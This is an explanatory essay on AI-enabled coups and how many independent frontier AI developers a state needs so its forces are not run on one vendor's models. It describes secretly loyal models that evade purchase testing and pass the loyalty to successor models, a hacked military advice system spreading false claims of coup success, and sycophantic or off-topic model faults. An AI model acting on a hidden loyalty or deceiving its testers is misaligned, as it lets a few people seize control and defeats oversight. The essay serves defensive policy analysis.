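# Will there be enough independent frontier AI developers to supply security forces with several vendors?

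## Why would a state buy its security forces' AI from several developers?

Vendor diversity means that a country's armed forces and police use AI from several suppliers that do not share an owner, a base model or a single point of failure. Some researchers recommend it as protection against AI-enabled coups, in which AI systems do work that once needed soldiers, officers and officials. If one company's AI runs every automated unit, whoever controls that company, or has secretly tampered with its models, may be able to take control of all those units at once. Using several suppliers would limit that person to some of the units.

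A frontier developer trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. A vendor supplies AI that a security force uses, whether or not the vendor trained the underlying model. Vendors are independent to the degree that someone could compromise, cut off or capture one without doing the same to the others.

### Dividing the armed forces

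The idea is older than AI. In counterbalancing, a ruler keeps separate armed organisations so that one can resist a coup by another, for example by adding a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia to the regular army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that the added force must answer to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters need to seize.

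In Syria, a force built as a counterweight (a force able to stop or credibly deter the strongest one) became a threat itself, and the president needed other counterweights to contain it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a comparison of Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, describes the episode. Hafez al-Asad took power in 1970, in a country with fifteen successful coups since 1949. To guard against another, he created the Defense Companies under his brother Rifaat, and they later had priority for the newest tanks. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. Rifaat's four brigades were by then the largest force in Damascus, so Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The standoff lasted more than a month. Religious leaders reportedly told their followers to quit the Defense Companies, and Rifaat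 backed down after meeting his brother face to face.

In 1973, Nazim Kzar, the Iraqi regime's sole security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support, because Iraq had no second security force to counter him. The number of Iraqi security agencies grew from then on.

Quinlivan argues that a parallel force must be large, loyal and close enough to engage disloyal troops around the centres of government, and must have the same kind of weapons as the regular army, so that officers weighing a coup take it into account. It does not have to match the army or be able to beat it in a civil war. Size alone is not enough, since Iraq's party militia, the Popular Army, reached perhaps 650,000 during the war with Iran and still frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

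Three regimes that survived provide little support for a general claim. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin makes this complaint about much of the earlier literature, because a study that looks only at rulers who stayed in office cannot show whether counterbalancing kept them there. Belkin and Schofer identified a related problem in 2003, when they measured countries' underlying coup risk by the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the government and the record of past coups. They pointed out that coups may be rare in high-risk countries as well as in low-risk ones, so a decade without a coup is weak evidence that a country is safe.

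De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including how each force was supervised, equipped and deployed. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she used data of this kind and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. She found no sign that it deters people from trying. Rulers who counterbalance face about as many attempts as one would otherwise expect, and creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

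De Bruin's explanation for the failures matters for AI. The political scientist Jonathan Powell had expected, in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, that divided forces would make it harder for plotters to coordinate. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found more support for the idea that members of the extra force resist because a new regime may demote or disband them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes this mechanism in detail.

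The danger of creating a new counterweight depends on its type. New popular militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin attributes the extra attempts to resentment in the regular army, but she concedes that she cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. She also finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. A reviewer for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, already doubted that counterbalancing was a good way to prevent coups before reading her book, and considered her findings consistent with that view.

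The historical case for dividing the forces is that it helps make coups fail, though it carries some risk of provoking them and making them bloodier. De Bruin also limits this case to traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has.

### When software replaces soldiers

A ruler or plotter who commands human soldiers always runs the risk that they will refuse to take part, as Rifaat al-Asad's men could when their sheikhs told them to leave. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could seize a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the premise that AI will remove this risk. They mean AI much more capable than what existed when they published in April 2025. Such systems would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could run drones and robots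 without human soldiers. They argue that military competition will push armed forces to deploy these systems quickly. An army that has done so no longer depends on thousands of people each deciding to obey.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading developer, though an official, an employee or a foreign state could also be behind one. If AI systems had taken over most of the research inside the company, the executive could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would help build the one after it and pass the loyalty on, until eventually a descendant was installed in military equipment. No human engineer would need to be involved in the tampering. In 2025 the three thought this would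 be very hard to do unnoticed with a prominent model, because it took a lot of skilled human work and the known examples of trained deception were crude. They worry that automated research will remove the need for that human work and that better models will be capable of more sophisticated deception.

The report recommends that armed forces test the AI they buy, but tests may miss tampering. The tampering may have happened long before the purchase, and the tampered systems inside the company could put great effort into passing the tests. If one developer is far ahead of the rest, it may also be the only organisation with the expertise to inspect its own models, and the inspection would then provide little assurance.

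Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. Relying on a single AI supplier makes this easier, because the same hidden loyalty in the supplier's systems can make some units join the coup and keep the others from responding.

An honest supplier can create the same exposure by accident. If one developer's AI designs most of a country's military systems in a hurry, it may reuse techniques and software across them. A few vulnerabilities would then let an outside attacker disable or seize most of the force. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event or flaw disables or compromises several systems or vendors at once.

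Forethought therefore recommends that states not develop military AI with a single provider. The report's appendix specifies that there should be enough providers that no one could stage a coup by subverting just one of them, and that these providers must not all depend on the same developer's AI. Several developers should therefore supply the AI that designs military systems as well as the AI that pilots them. Developers of similar capability could also supply systems that monitor one another in high-stakes settings, which would be impossible if one developer were far ahead of the rest.

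De Bruin's main mechanism does not carry over to AI, at least not directly. Presidential guards resist coups because they fear for their positions, and drones have no such motive. A second vendor supplies machines that are outside the plot, but whether they resist it depends on their design and on the people who command them.

Another part of Quinlivan's analysis applies better to AI. The more units a coup requires, the more conspirators must talk to one another, and the more likely they are to be discovered. If one vendor supplies all the automated forces, a conspiracy to capture them could need only an executive and obedient software. If a second vendor supplies a comparable share, the plotter must also corrupt that company or break into its systems, which restores some of the risk of exposure.

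Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar hope that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, who would be deterred if they saw no easy opening. De Bruin's data give that hope little support, because soldiers kept attempting coups against rulers who had counterbalanced. Company executives may be more cautious than soldiers because they have fortunes to lose, but nobody has data on that. It seems safer to value having several vendors for the chance of stopping a coup attempt than for the chance of deterring one.

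Her finding about new forces may also apply to automated ones. If a state gives one vendor its whole automated force and then announces a second supplier, anyone who has already corrupted the first has a reason to act before the second arrives. The state can avoid creating that incentive by buying from several vendors from the start, while the systems are still too limited to seize a capital. This is only an inference from human armies, though recent work on dictators, such as *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), also treats timing as essential to whether a ruler can safely divide the forces.

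There are two larger difficulties. The first is that the single-provider rule, which Forethought offers as an answer to secret loyalties, does not stop a head of state whom every vendor's systems obey by design. The report proposes separate rules on command for that case. The second is that the same report expects the number of frontier developers to fall, because of rising costs, accelerating research and perhaps a centralised project (a single national effort into which frontier development is merged). A state would be least likely to find several strong developers when one had pulled far ahead, which is when it would need them most.

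### Where vendors can be separate or joined

Two companies with different names and different shareholders may still fail together. They can be separate or joined at four layers.

1. **Chips and cloud.** Models need processors and data centres. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, points out that most advanced AI work runs on Nvidia's processors, so that a flaw in their built-in software, a faulty driver or a break in supply could degrade several vendors' systems together.
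2. **Base model.** This is the general-purpose model from which a military product starts. Two contractors who adapt the same developer's model both inherit whatever somebody has hidden in it.
3. **Integrating software.** An integrator is a company whose software connects AI models to military data, users and weapons. Palantir and Anduril are the examples that prue gives, with the warning that their entrenchment across agencies creates a dependency of its own. A force may run four models through one integrator.
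4. **Owner and government.** One investor may control two vendors, or one government may be able to give orders to all of them.

The layer that matters most depends on the threat. The base model is the first place to look for a secret loyalty, and adding a second cloud provider doesn't protect against one if both clouds run the same model. Chips, cloud and ownership matter more when the threat is a sudden cut-off.

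Even separately trained models may share flaws, since developers use similar designs and overlapping internet data. The two incidents that prue describes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each involved a fault in only one company's model. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after a change in its training, and xAI's Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. A government that used both models and compared their answers might have noticed the faults.

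### Three tests

Buying from several vendors protects a state only if the vendors are capable and independent of each other, and their systems are in use. The parallel forces Quinlivan describes had to meet much the same conditions. A state with many suppliers may still not meet all three.

A capable vendor makes AI good enough to stop or credibly deter forces that run on the strongest vendor's AI. Its AI need not match the leader's, just as a presidential guard need not match the army. But a vendor is too weak, as Iraq's Popular Army was, if its systems lose every engagement or its experts cannot tell whether the leader's model contains something hidden. The number of capable vendors a state needs depends partly on the share of the force each one supplies.

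The vendors have to be separate at whichever of the four layers an attacker would use. Separation is also the hardest of the three conditions to observe from outside, because a contract names the supplier but may leave out whose model, cloud or integrating software the supplier uses.

Fielding is the condition that is hardest to see in procurement statistics, because a ministry can sign contracts with five companies while its units rely on one. In a scenario from Forethought's report, a military has several outside providers of AI advice, but most personnel use the same product because it is better than the others. A few officers who want to overthrow the government hack that system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. They then take the key government buildings without serious opposition, and the contracts with the other providers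 do nothing to prevent it.

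## How many independent vendors does a credible balance need?

No study specifies how many vendors are enough. Forethought says subverting one provider should never be enough for a coup, and two vendors might meet that standard in one country while five fall short in another. The number a state needs depends on what it wants the extra vendors to do, how much of the force each one equips, and how long the arrangement has to last.

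### Counting vendors by strength

A plain count treats a company that runs a few patrol drones as the equal of one that runs most of the army. Researchers on coups had the same problem with armies and palace guards. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, describe the measure that Pilster and Böhmelt had used in earlier work, the effective number of military organisations. The formula comes from Laakso and Taagepera, who proposed it in 1979 for counting political parties:

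N = 1 / Σs²

Here s is one organisation's share of total personnel, and Σs² is the sum of the squared shares. A country with a single army has an N of 1, and one with three equal organisations has an N of 3. Unequal shares pull N below the number of organisations, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest. Pilster and Böhmelt included every military or paramilitary body able to fight on the ground, counting regular soldiers and active reserves but not standing reserve forces. The country averages for 1976 to 2014 run from 1 to just under 3, so a state with an effective number of four AI vendors would have no close parallel among human armies.

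For vendors, s should be the share of the force's fighting power that runs on each vendor's AI, regardless of contract value. Vendors that share the layer under attack should also count as one. Four vendors that each supply a quarter of the force give an N of 4. If three of them have adapted the same developer's model, they count as one vendor with a 75% share when assessing the threat of a secret loyalty in that model, and N falls to 1.6.

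Researchers disagree about whether a higher effective number protects a ruler. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that the risk of a coup falls until a country has about two equally strong military organisations, and may rise again after that. Data for 1975 to 1999 supported this U-shape for coup attempts but not for their success. De Bruin found nearly the reverse, with fewer successful coups but no fewer attempts. Powell concluded in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* that counterbalancing does deter coups. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement*, describes Powell's results more narrowly, reporting that the effective number made no significant difference to attempts or outcomes, while the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both.

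Böhmelt and Pilster found the turning point at two by counting organisations with their own soldiers and commanders, so it isn't an argument for exactly two vendors. One army can use four vendors without splitting its command. Their result also concerns coup attempts, whereas the better reason for having several vendors is to make an attempt fail.

### When one vendor outweighs the rest

If one vendor's AI runs more than half of the force, whoever controls that vendor has more strength than everyone else combined. A balance therefore requires that no vendor's part of the force be stronger than all the others together.

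Suppose three vendors equip 50%, 30% and 20% of a force. The effective number of vendors is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, and the largest vendor equips as much of the force as the other two combined. If the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, there are still three vendors, but the effective number falls to about 2.2 and the largest equips more than the other two combined.

The effective number cannot replace the majority condition, but it helps at the extremes. Some vendor must hold more than half the force if the number is below 2, and none can if it is 4 or above. Between 2 and 4, one has to look at the shares themselves. A force split 55/15/15/15 has an effective number of 2.7, slightly higher than that of the 50/30/20 force, but its largest vendor holds more than the other three combined. Going by the figures for human armies, most countries that buy from several vendors would probably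 fall between 2 and 4.

The majority condition is too strict in one respect. A counterweight only has to stop or deter a coup, not win a civil war, and a vendor that supplies 30% of the force might manage that against one that supplies 70%.

In another respect it is too lenient, because it assumes that everyone outside the plot will fight. In a 40/30/30 split, the largest vendor's systems lose to the other two together but beat either one alone, so a plotter who controls the largest vendor's systems only has to keep one of the others out of the fight. A national split of 50/30/20 also offers little protection if the largest vendor runs four fifths of the machines around the capital. A ministry would do better to calculate the shares twice, once for the whole force and once for the units that could reach the seat of government within a few hours.

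### Two, three and a spare

With two vendors, a state can use either one to counter the other. If their systems disagree about whether an order is genuine, officers will know that something is wrong but not which system is at fault. Unless the security forces are split exactly evenly between the vendors, one will outweigh the other.

A state needs at least three vendors for the honest ones to outweigh any single compromised one. Shares of 40%, 35% and 25% would work, because each vendor has less than half. If all vendors have equal shares and f of them are compromised, the state needs at least f + 1 honest vendors to outweigh them, or 2f + 1 in total. It therefore needs at least three vendors if one is compromised and five if two are.

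A vendor may also leave, or the government may drop it. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in operations involving autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the department had no other AI vendor on its classified systems. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, explaining that he could not simply switch on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. By May the department had agreements with eight companies. An Oracle executive said that officials wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers".

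The migration took months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that it was nearing its end. An appeals court upheld the supply chain risk label later that month, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. A vendor can cause similar trouble without being banned. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that a supplier's usage policies, updates or withdrawal can each change what an army can do.

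A spare vendor is therefore useful only if it is already connected and in use, and if a workable balance remains when another vendor goes. If the 50/30/20 force loses its smallest vendor and the affected units stand idle, the remaining shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, which gives the larger vendor a majority. Any three-vendor force has this weakness, because two unequal vendors can never meet the majority condition.

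Four vendors can survive one departure if the largest is no stronger than the third and fourth combined, because losing the second largest does the most damage. A 30/30/20/20 split meets this condition, but a 40/30/20/10 split does not, because losing the second vendor leaves the largest with 40 against a combined 30. In general, a state that wants to outweigh f compromised vendors even after d others have left needs at least 2f + 1 + d vendors with fairly even shares.

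### The Byzantine generals

A theorem from computer science is sometimes a reason to ask for more vendors. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied how a group can agree when some of its members lie. In their problem, generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his order. Traitors may tell different colleagues different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, with ordinary messages, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which means four for one traitor and seven for two.

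Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot cope with one traitor among them. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him the order was to retreat. The first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and told the second lieutenant to retreat, the second must retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

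A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true reports and only one false one. If the commander lies, the lieutenants all compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. The proof that 3f generals cannot cope with f traitors builds on the case of three. If they could, three generals could each act for a third of the larger group and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

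The four-general minimum for one traitor no longer applies when messages carry unforgeable signatures. If a treacherous commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can compare them and identify him as the traitor, so three generals are enough. Armed forces can sign their messages digitally, which already weakens the case for four vendors.

A more basic reason to doubt that 3f + 1 is the right number of vendors is that the theorem is about reaching agreement, which stopping a coup may not require. If coups fail mainly because some soldiers resist, as De Bruin argues, loyal forces may be enough to stop one even if they respond in different ways, with some fighting and others guarding a ministry or refusing to move.

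The theorem also leaves out most of what makes a coup dangerous. It gives every general equal weight, but one vendor's systems may make up two thirds of the force. Lamport and colleagues also assume that every message arrives and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing one, but a competent plotter would begin by cutting communications. Finally, the traitors in the theorem can only lie, while a compromised drone can also attack the other vendors' systems.

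The result does apply where systems from several vendors must agree on one answer with no human to arbitrate, for example on whether a command is authentic. Lamport and colleagues had a related use in mind, a missile defence system in which several computers calculate the same result and take a majority vote. With three computers, the two working ones can outvote a faulty one if they start from the same input. If all the computers rely on one broken radar, they will agree on a false picture, and adding more computers will not help.

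### Losing vendors over time

A number of vendors that is adequate at the time of purchase may not stay adequate. For example, a state might start with five vendors, each with a 10% chance every year of dropping out through bankruptcy, merger, a ban or its own decision. If the departures are unrelated and no vendor is replaced, each vendor has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of remaining after five years, and the chance that at least three remain is about 67%.

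If the state started with only the three vendors it needs, it would have a 21% chance of still having all of them. It would need to start with eight to raise the chance of keeping at least three above 90%. The 10% yearly loss rate is assumed, not measured, but the calculation shows how quickly a modest rate uses up the spare vendors. Recruiting new vendors as old ones leave is likely to be cheaper than starting with eight.

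The same kind of illustrative calculation applies to compromise. If each of three vendors independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that two or more are compromised is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If there is also a 5% chance of a common cause that compromises all three at once, which is plausible given the similar designs and training data that prue describes, that figure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%. The chance that all three are compromised rises proportionally far more, from 0.1% to about 5.1%.

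### Do more vendors mean more ways in?

Every additional vendor brings more employees to bribe, more software to tamper with and another connection into military networks. Scott Sagan raised a similar worry about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that adding security forces can backfire because one bad guard may defeat the whole system (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to one another (social shirking), and managers who feel safer may take greater risks (overcompensation). In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error.

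Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that a larger guard force is more likely to contain a traitor but noted that each traitor then matters less. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, whereas one traitor among twenty guards should make little difference. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, so that nobody does anything critical alone.

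The 10% illustration shows both effects for vendors of equal strength:

| Vendors | At least one compromised | More than half compromised | More than half, with a 5% common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The objection holds for some threats. A spy who wants war plans, or a saboteur who wants to start a fight, needs to compromise only one vendor, so seven vendors are an easier target than one. A plotter who has to control most of the force is much less likely to succeed. The last column shows that adding vendors beyond five reduces the risk very little while the common cause remains. No number of vendors can bring the risk below 5%, so at that stage the money is better spent on making the vendors more separate.

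The table holds each vendor's risk at 10%, which may make larger numbers of vendors look safer than they are. Bunn mentions evidence that American nuclear plants, told to add guards after the September 2001 attacks, were hiring in a hurry with weaker background checks. A ministry rushing to approve new AI suppliers could also vet them less carefully. Without a common cause, though, each of three vendors would need a risk of nearly 20% before the three together were as dangerous as a single vendor at 10%.

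A shared weakness is the bigger worry. Linking three vendors together could create a flaw that exposes all of them and that a single vendor would not have had. A probability of about 7.4% for such a flaw is enough to cancel the whole benefit of using three vendors.

Nobody knows the true values for vendors, and Bunn shows how much can depend on them. In Sagan's example of shirking, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn replaced the subtraction with a 15% proportional cut, the force no longer became useless. He proposed settling such questions with mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already have to undergo. Armed forces could test AI suppliers this way, by having a team take over one vendor's systems and seeing how far it gets into the others'.

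### Minimum numbers for different aims

A vendor counts toward these minimums only if it is capable, separate from the others and in use. The entries that rely on the loyal vendors' systems outweighing a rival also assume that those systems act together.

| Aim | Minimum vendors | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Have a rival to any one vendor | 2 | The weaker one can still act as a counterweight |
| Outweigh any one compromised vendor | 3 | No vendor has half of the force or more |
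| Outweigh one compromised vendor after another has left | 4 | The largest is weaker than the third and fourth combined |
| Outweigh any two compromised vendors | 5 | The two largest together have less than half |
| Let automated systems agree despite one traitor | 4, or 3 with unforgeable signatures | Messages arrive and their senders are known |
| Still have three vendors after five years | 5 for a 67% chance, 8 for over 90% | Each has a 10% yearly chance of leaving, with no replacements |

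## How many frontier developers are there now?

As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead in public AI models. Google is not far behind, while Meta and SpaceX have the computing power of frontier developers but weaker models. The United States therefore has two, three or five frontier developers, depending on how close to the lead a company must be to count. China has at least four serious developers. Their models are weaker than those of the American leaders but similar to one another in capability.

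### Ranking developers by their best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. For each test, Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits a curve relating a model's general capability to its expected result. A model's score is the capability level that best fits all its results. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index was launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

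Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. OpenAI's best public model had matched it by the end of that month, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, when the leaders were at 169. Gemini is therefore eight points behind the November record. Epoch AI compares a gap of that size to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

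The other developers have lower scores. SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, released a model in July that scores 155, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page. Meta's Muse Spark scores about the same in a mid-2026 table from Epoch AI. The leading Chinese developers score slightly lower in that table, with Alibaba and Z.ai at 153, Moonshot at 151 and DeepSeek at 150.

Two developers are within 5 points of the record, three are within 10 and five are within 20. All five are American. The four Chinese developers are between 20 and 25 points behind the record.

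This comparison is unfair to the lower-ranked companies because their scores are for models from April to July, and SpaceX, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released newer ones since. Comparing each model with the best public model on its release date is fairer. By that standard, Muse Spark was only three points behind in April, and the SpaceX and Chinese models were about seven to twelve points behind. This measure is still affected by chance timing. DeepSeek released V4 Pro one day after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had raised the record by three points, so V4 Pro's gap was twelve points instead of eight.

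Small differences in the scores mean little. Epoch's uncertainty range for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 162, which overlaps the range of 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5, the strongest Anthropic model in the same table. Scores also change when Epoch adds new tests and recalculates. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 161 to 163 over the summer without any change to the model.

The ECI has two biases that matter for security forces. Developers can tune their models to do well on known tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, which would inflate the scores of most of the Chinese developers. A highly specialised model may also score low despite being excellent at its one job, so a company whose AI only flies drones could be a capable vendor without ranking near the top of the index.

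Other rankings put the developers in a different order. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points. Google and Anthropic had 57, and the best Chinese models, from Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi, had 54. RANE (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 came third on that index in July, slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI. By late October, Google led a new version of the index with Gemini 4 Carbon, though Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use that model yet.

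The order changes again on tests of particular kinds of work. In the spreadsheet test reported in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were almost level at about 23%, although OpenAI is far ahead of Meta on the ECI. A ministry might therefore find that the top three vendors for logistics are different from the top three for intelligence analysis.

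All of these rankings leave out unreleased models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that the leading labs had more capable models in reserve, including some they considered too sensitive to release. Parekh cites a later Axios report that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubt that their companies' best internal models can be released safely. If those models are much better than the public ones, Anthropic and OpenAI may lead Google by more than they do in these rankings.

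### Two, three and five within a year

Observers changed their count of leading American companies several times in 2026. Around the start of the year, FutureSearch judged Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be effectively tied, with xAI and Meta behind. By early summer, many people saw a race between only Anthropic and OpenAI. After SpaceX released Grok 4.5 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors, counted "five very credible AI players in the US alone".

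A month later, Axios reported that SpaceX and Meta had regained ground but not caught up, and that Google looked shakier after losing several prominent researchers, including its chief scientist. In mid-September, OpenAI and Anthropic had made all ten of the highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's *Models* page. Google came back in October with Gemini 4. By late November, Parekh was again calling the frontier a two-horse race.

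The counts differ partly because the sources define a frontier developer differently. *The Warring States Period* counts companies with the money and determination to keep trying, so its five include SpaceX and Meta, even though it concedes that Grok 4.5 is "not a true frontier model" and that Muse Spark 1.1 is not leading edge. FutureSearch and Parekh counted only companies at the very top.

The lead does change hands often. No model since GPT-4 has held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for close to a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time in first place was about seven weeks. Lower-ranked models fall even faster. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third when it came out in February 2026 and later ranked 38th, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page.

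Armed forces take much longer than seven weeks to connect a new supplier to classified systems, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Anthropic, so they cannot pick vendors by who leads this month. It makes more sense to look for companies likely to stay near the top for several years, and computing power and money predict that better than a test score does.

### Counting by computing capacity

Developers need computing capacity to train models and run them for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

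| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI (2026) estimates their capacity from evidence such as electrical power and spending, and uses a simulation to turn the uncertainty in each input into a range. The ranges for Google and Meta are especially wide because both companies also use their chips for other products, and Google rents many out. Google may have had more capacity than OpenAI, or little more than half as much.

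By this criterion there are five American frontier developers, and they are fairly evenly matched. Treating the medians as shares of the five companies' total gives an effective number of 4.5 developers. However, the figures cover all uses of the companies' chips, and OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing to serve users.

The table is also a year old, and the newer figures are for spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and shows it growing faster than OpenAI's, so Anthropic has probably closed some of the gap. SpaceX has expanded its data centres quickly but rents part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, so its own models may not have gained much.

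Epoch started with American companies because it knows them best, but it also believes these five had the most computing power in the world. Chinese developers have much less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Moonshot ran into this limit in July with Kimi K3, one of the best models in the world. Three days after unveiling it, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. An army could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, if it had enough of them.

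### Who can pay for the next model

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had over $10 billion. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as these two American companies do.

Revenue does not yet cover the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the same quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. Both companies depend on investors who expect very fast growth to continue.

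The best reason to keep counting Meta and SpaceX is that they, like Google, have other businesses that can pay for repeated attempts. *The Warring States Period* lists recent fundraising by three Chinese developers: more than $7 billion for DeepSeek, $4 billion for Z.ai and $2 billion for Moonshot. Together, these sums would cover about four months of Anthropic's current spending on computing.

### Why the market looks larger than it is

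The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gives much higher counts. Its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

The figure of 47 is a poor guide to the supply for security forces, because a company can be counted even if its model is far below the frontier. The OECD was studying competition for ordinary customers, and its total does not show how many companies built on someone else's base model and so are not fully independent.

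The brief also counts the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. That number rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. A developer can reach this frontier through low prices without having the best overall performance, so the count may overstate how many vendors could meet a defence ministry's needs.

The OECD's method can count a weak model as frontier and leave out one that nearly matches the best. Suppose the best model scores 90 on a test and costs $10 for a given amount of work. A model that scores 60 and costs $1 is on the frontier if nothing equally good costs less. A model that scores 89 and costs $11 is not, because the best model scores higher and costs less. Yet an army looking for an alternative to the best model would want the one that scores 89.

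The eight developers are also divided between the United States and China. Neither country's forces are likely to use the other's models, so neither country can treat all eight as potential vendors. A developer typically stays on this frontier for only a few months. The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" despite the growth.

### Developers by country

A state that wants vendor diversity can count only the developers it can buy from. The United States has three near the top, but the Pentagon has shut out Anthropic, which leaves OpenAI and Google. It needs three vendors to outweigh a single compromised one, so it has to add Meta or SpaceX and accept a weaker model.

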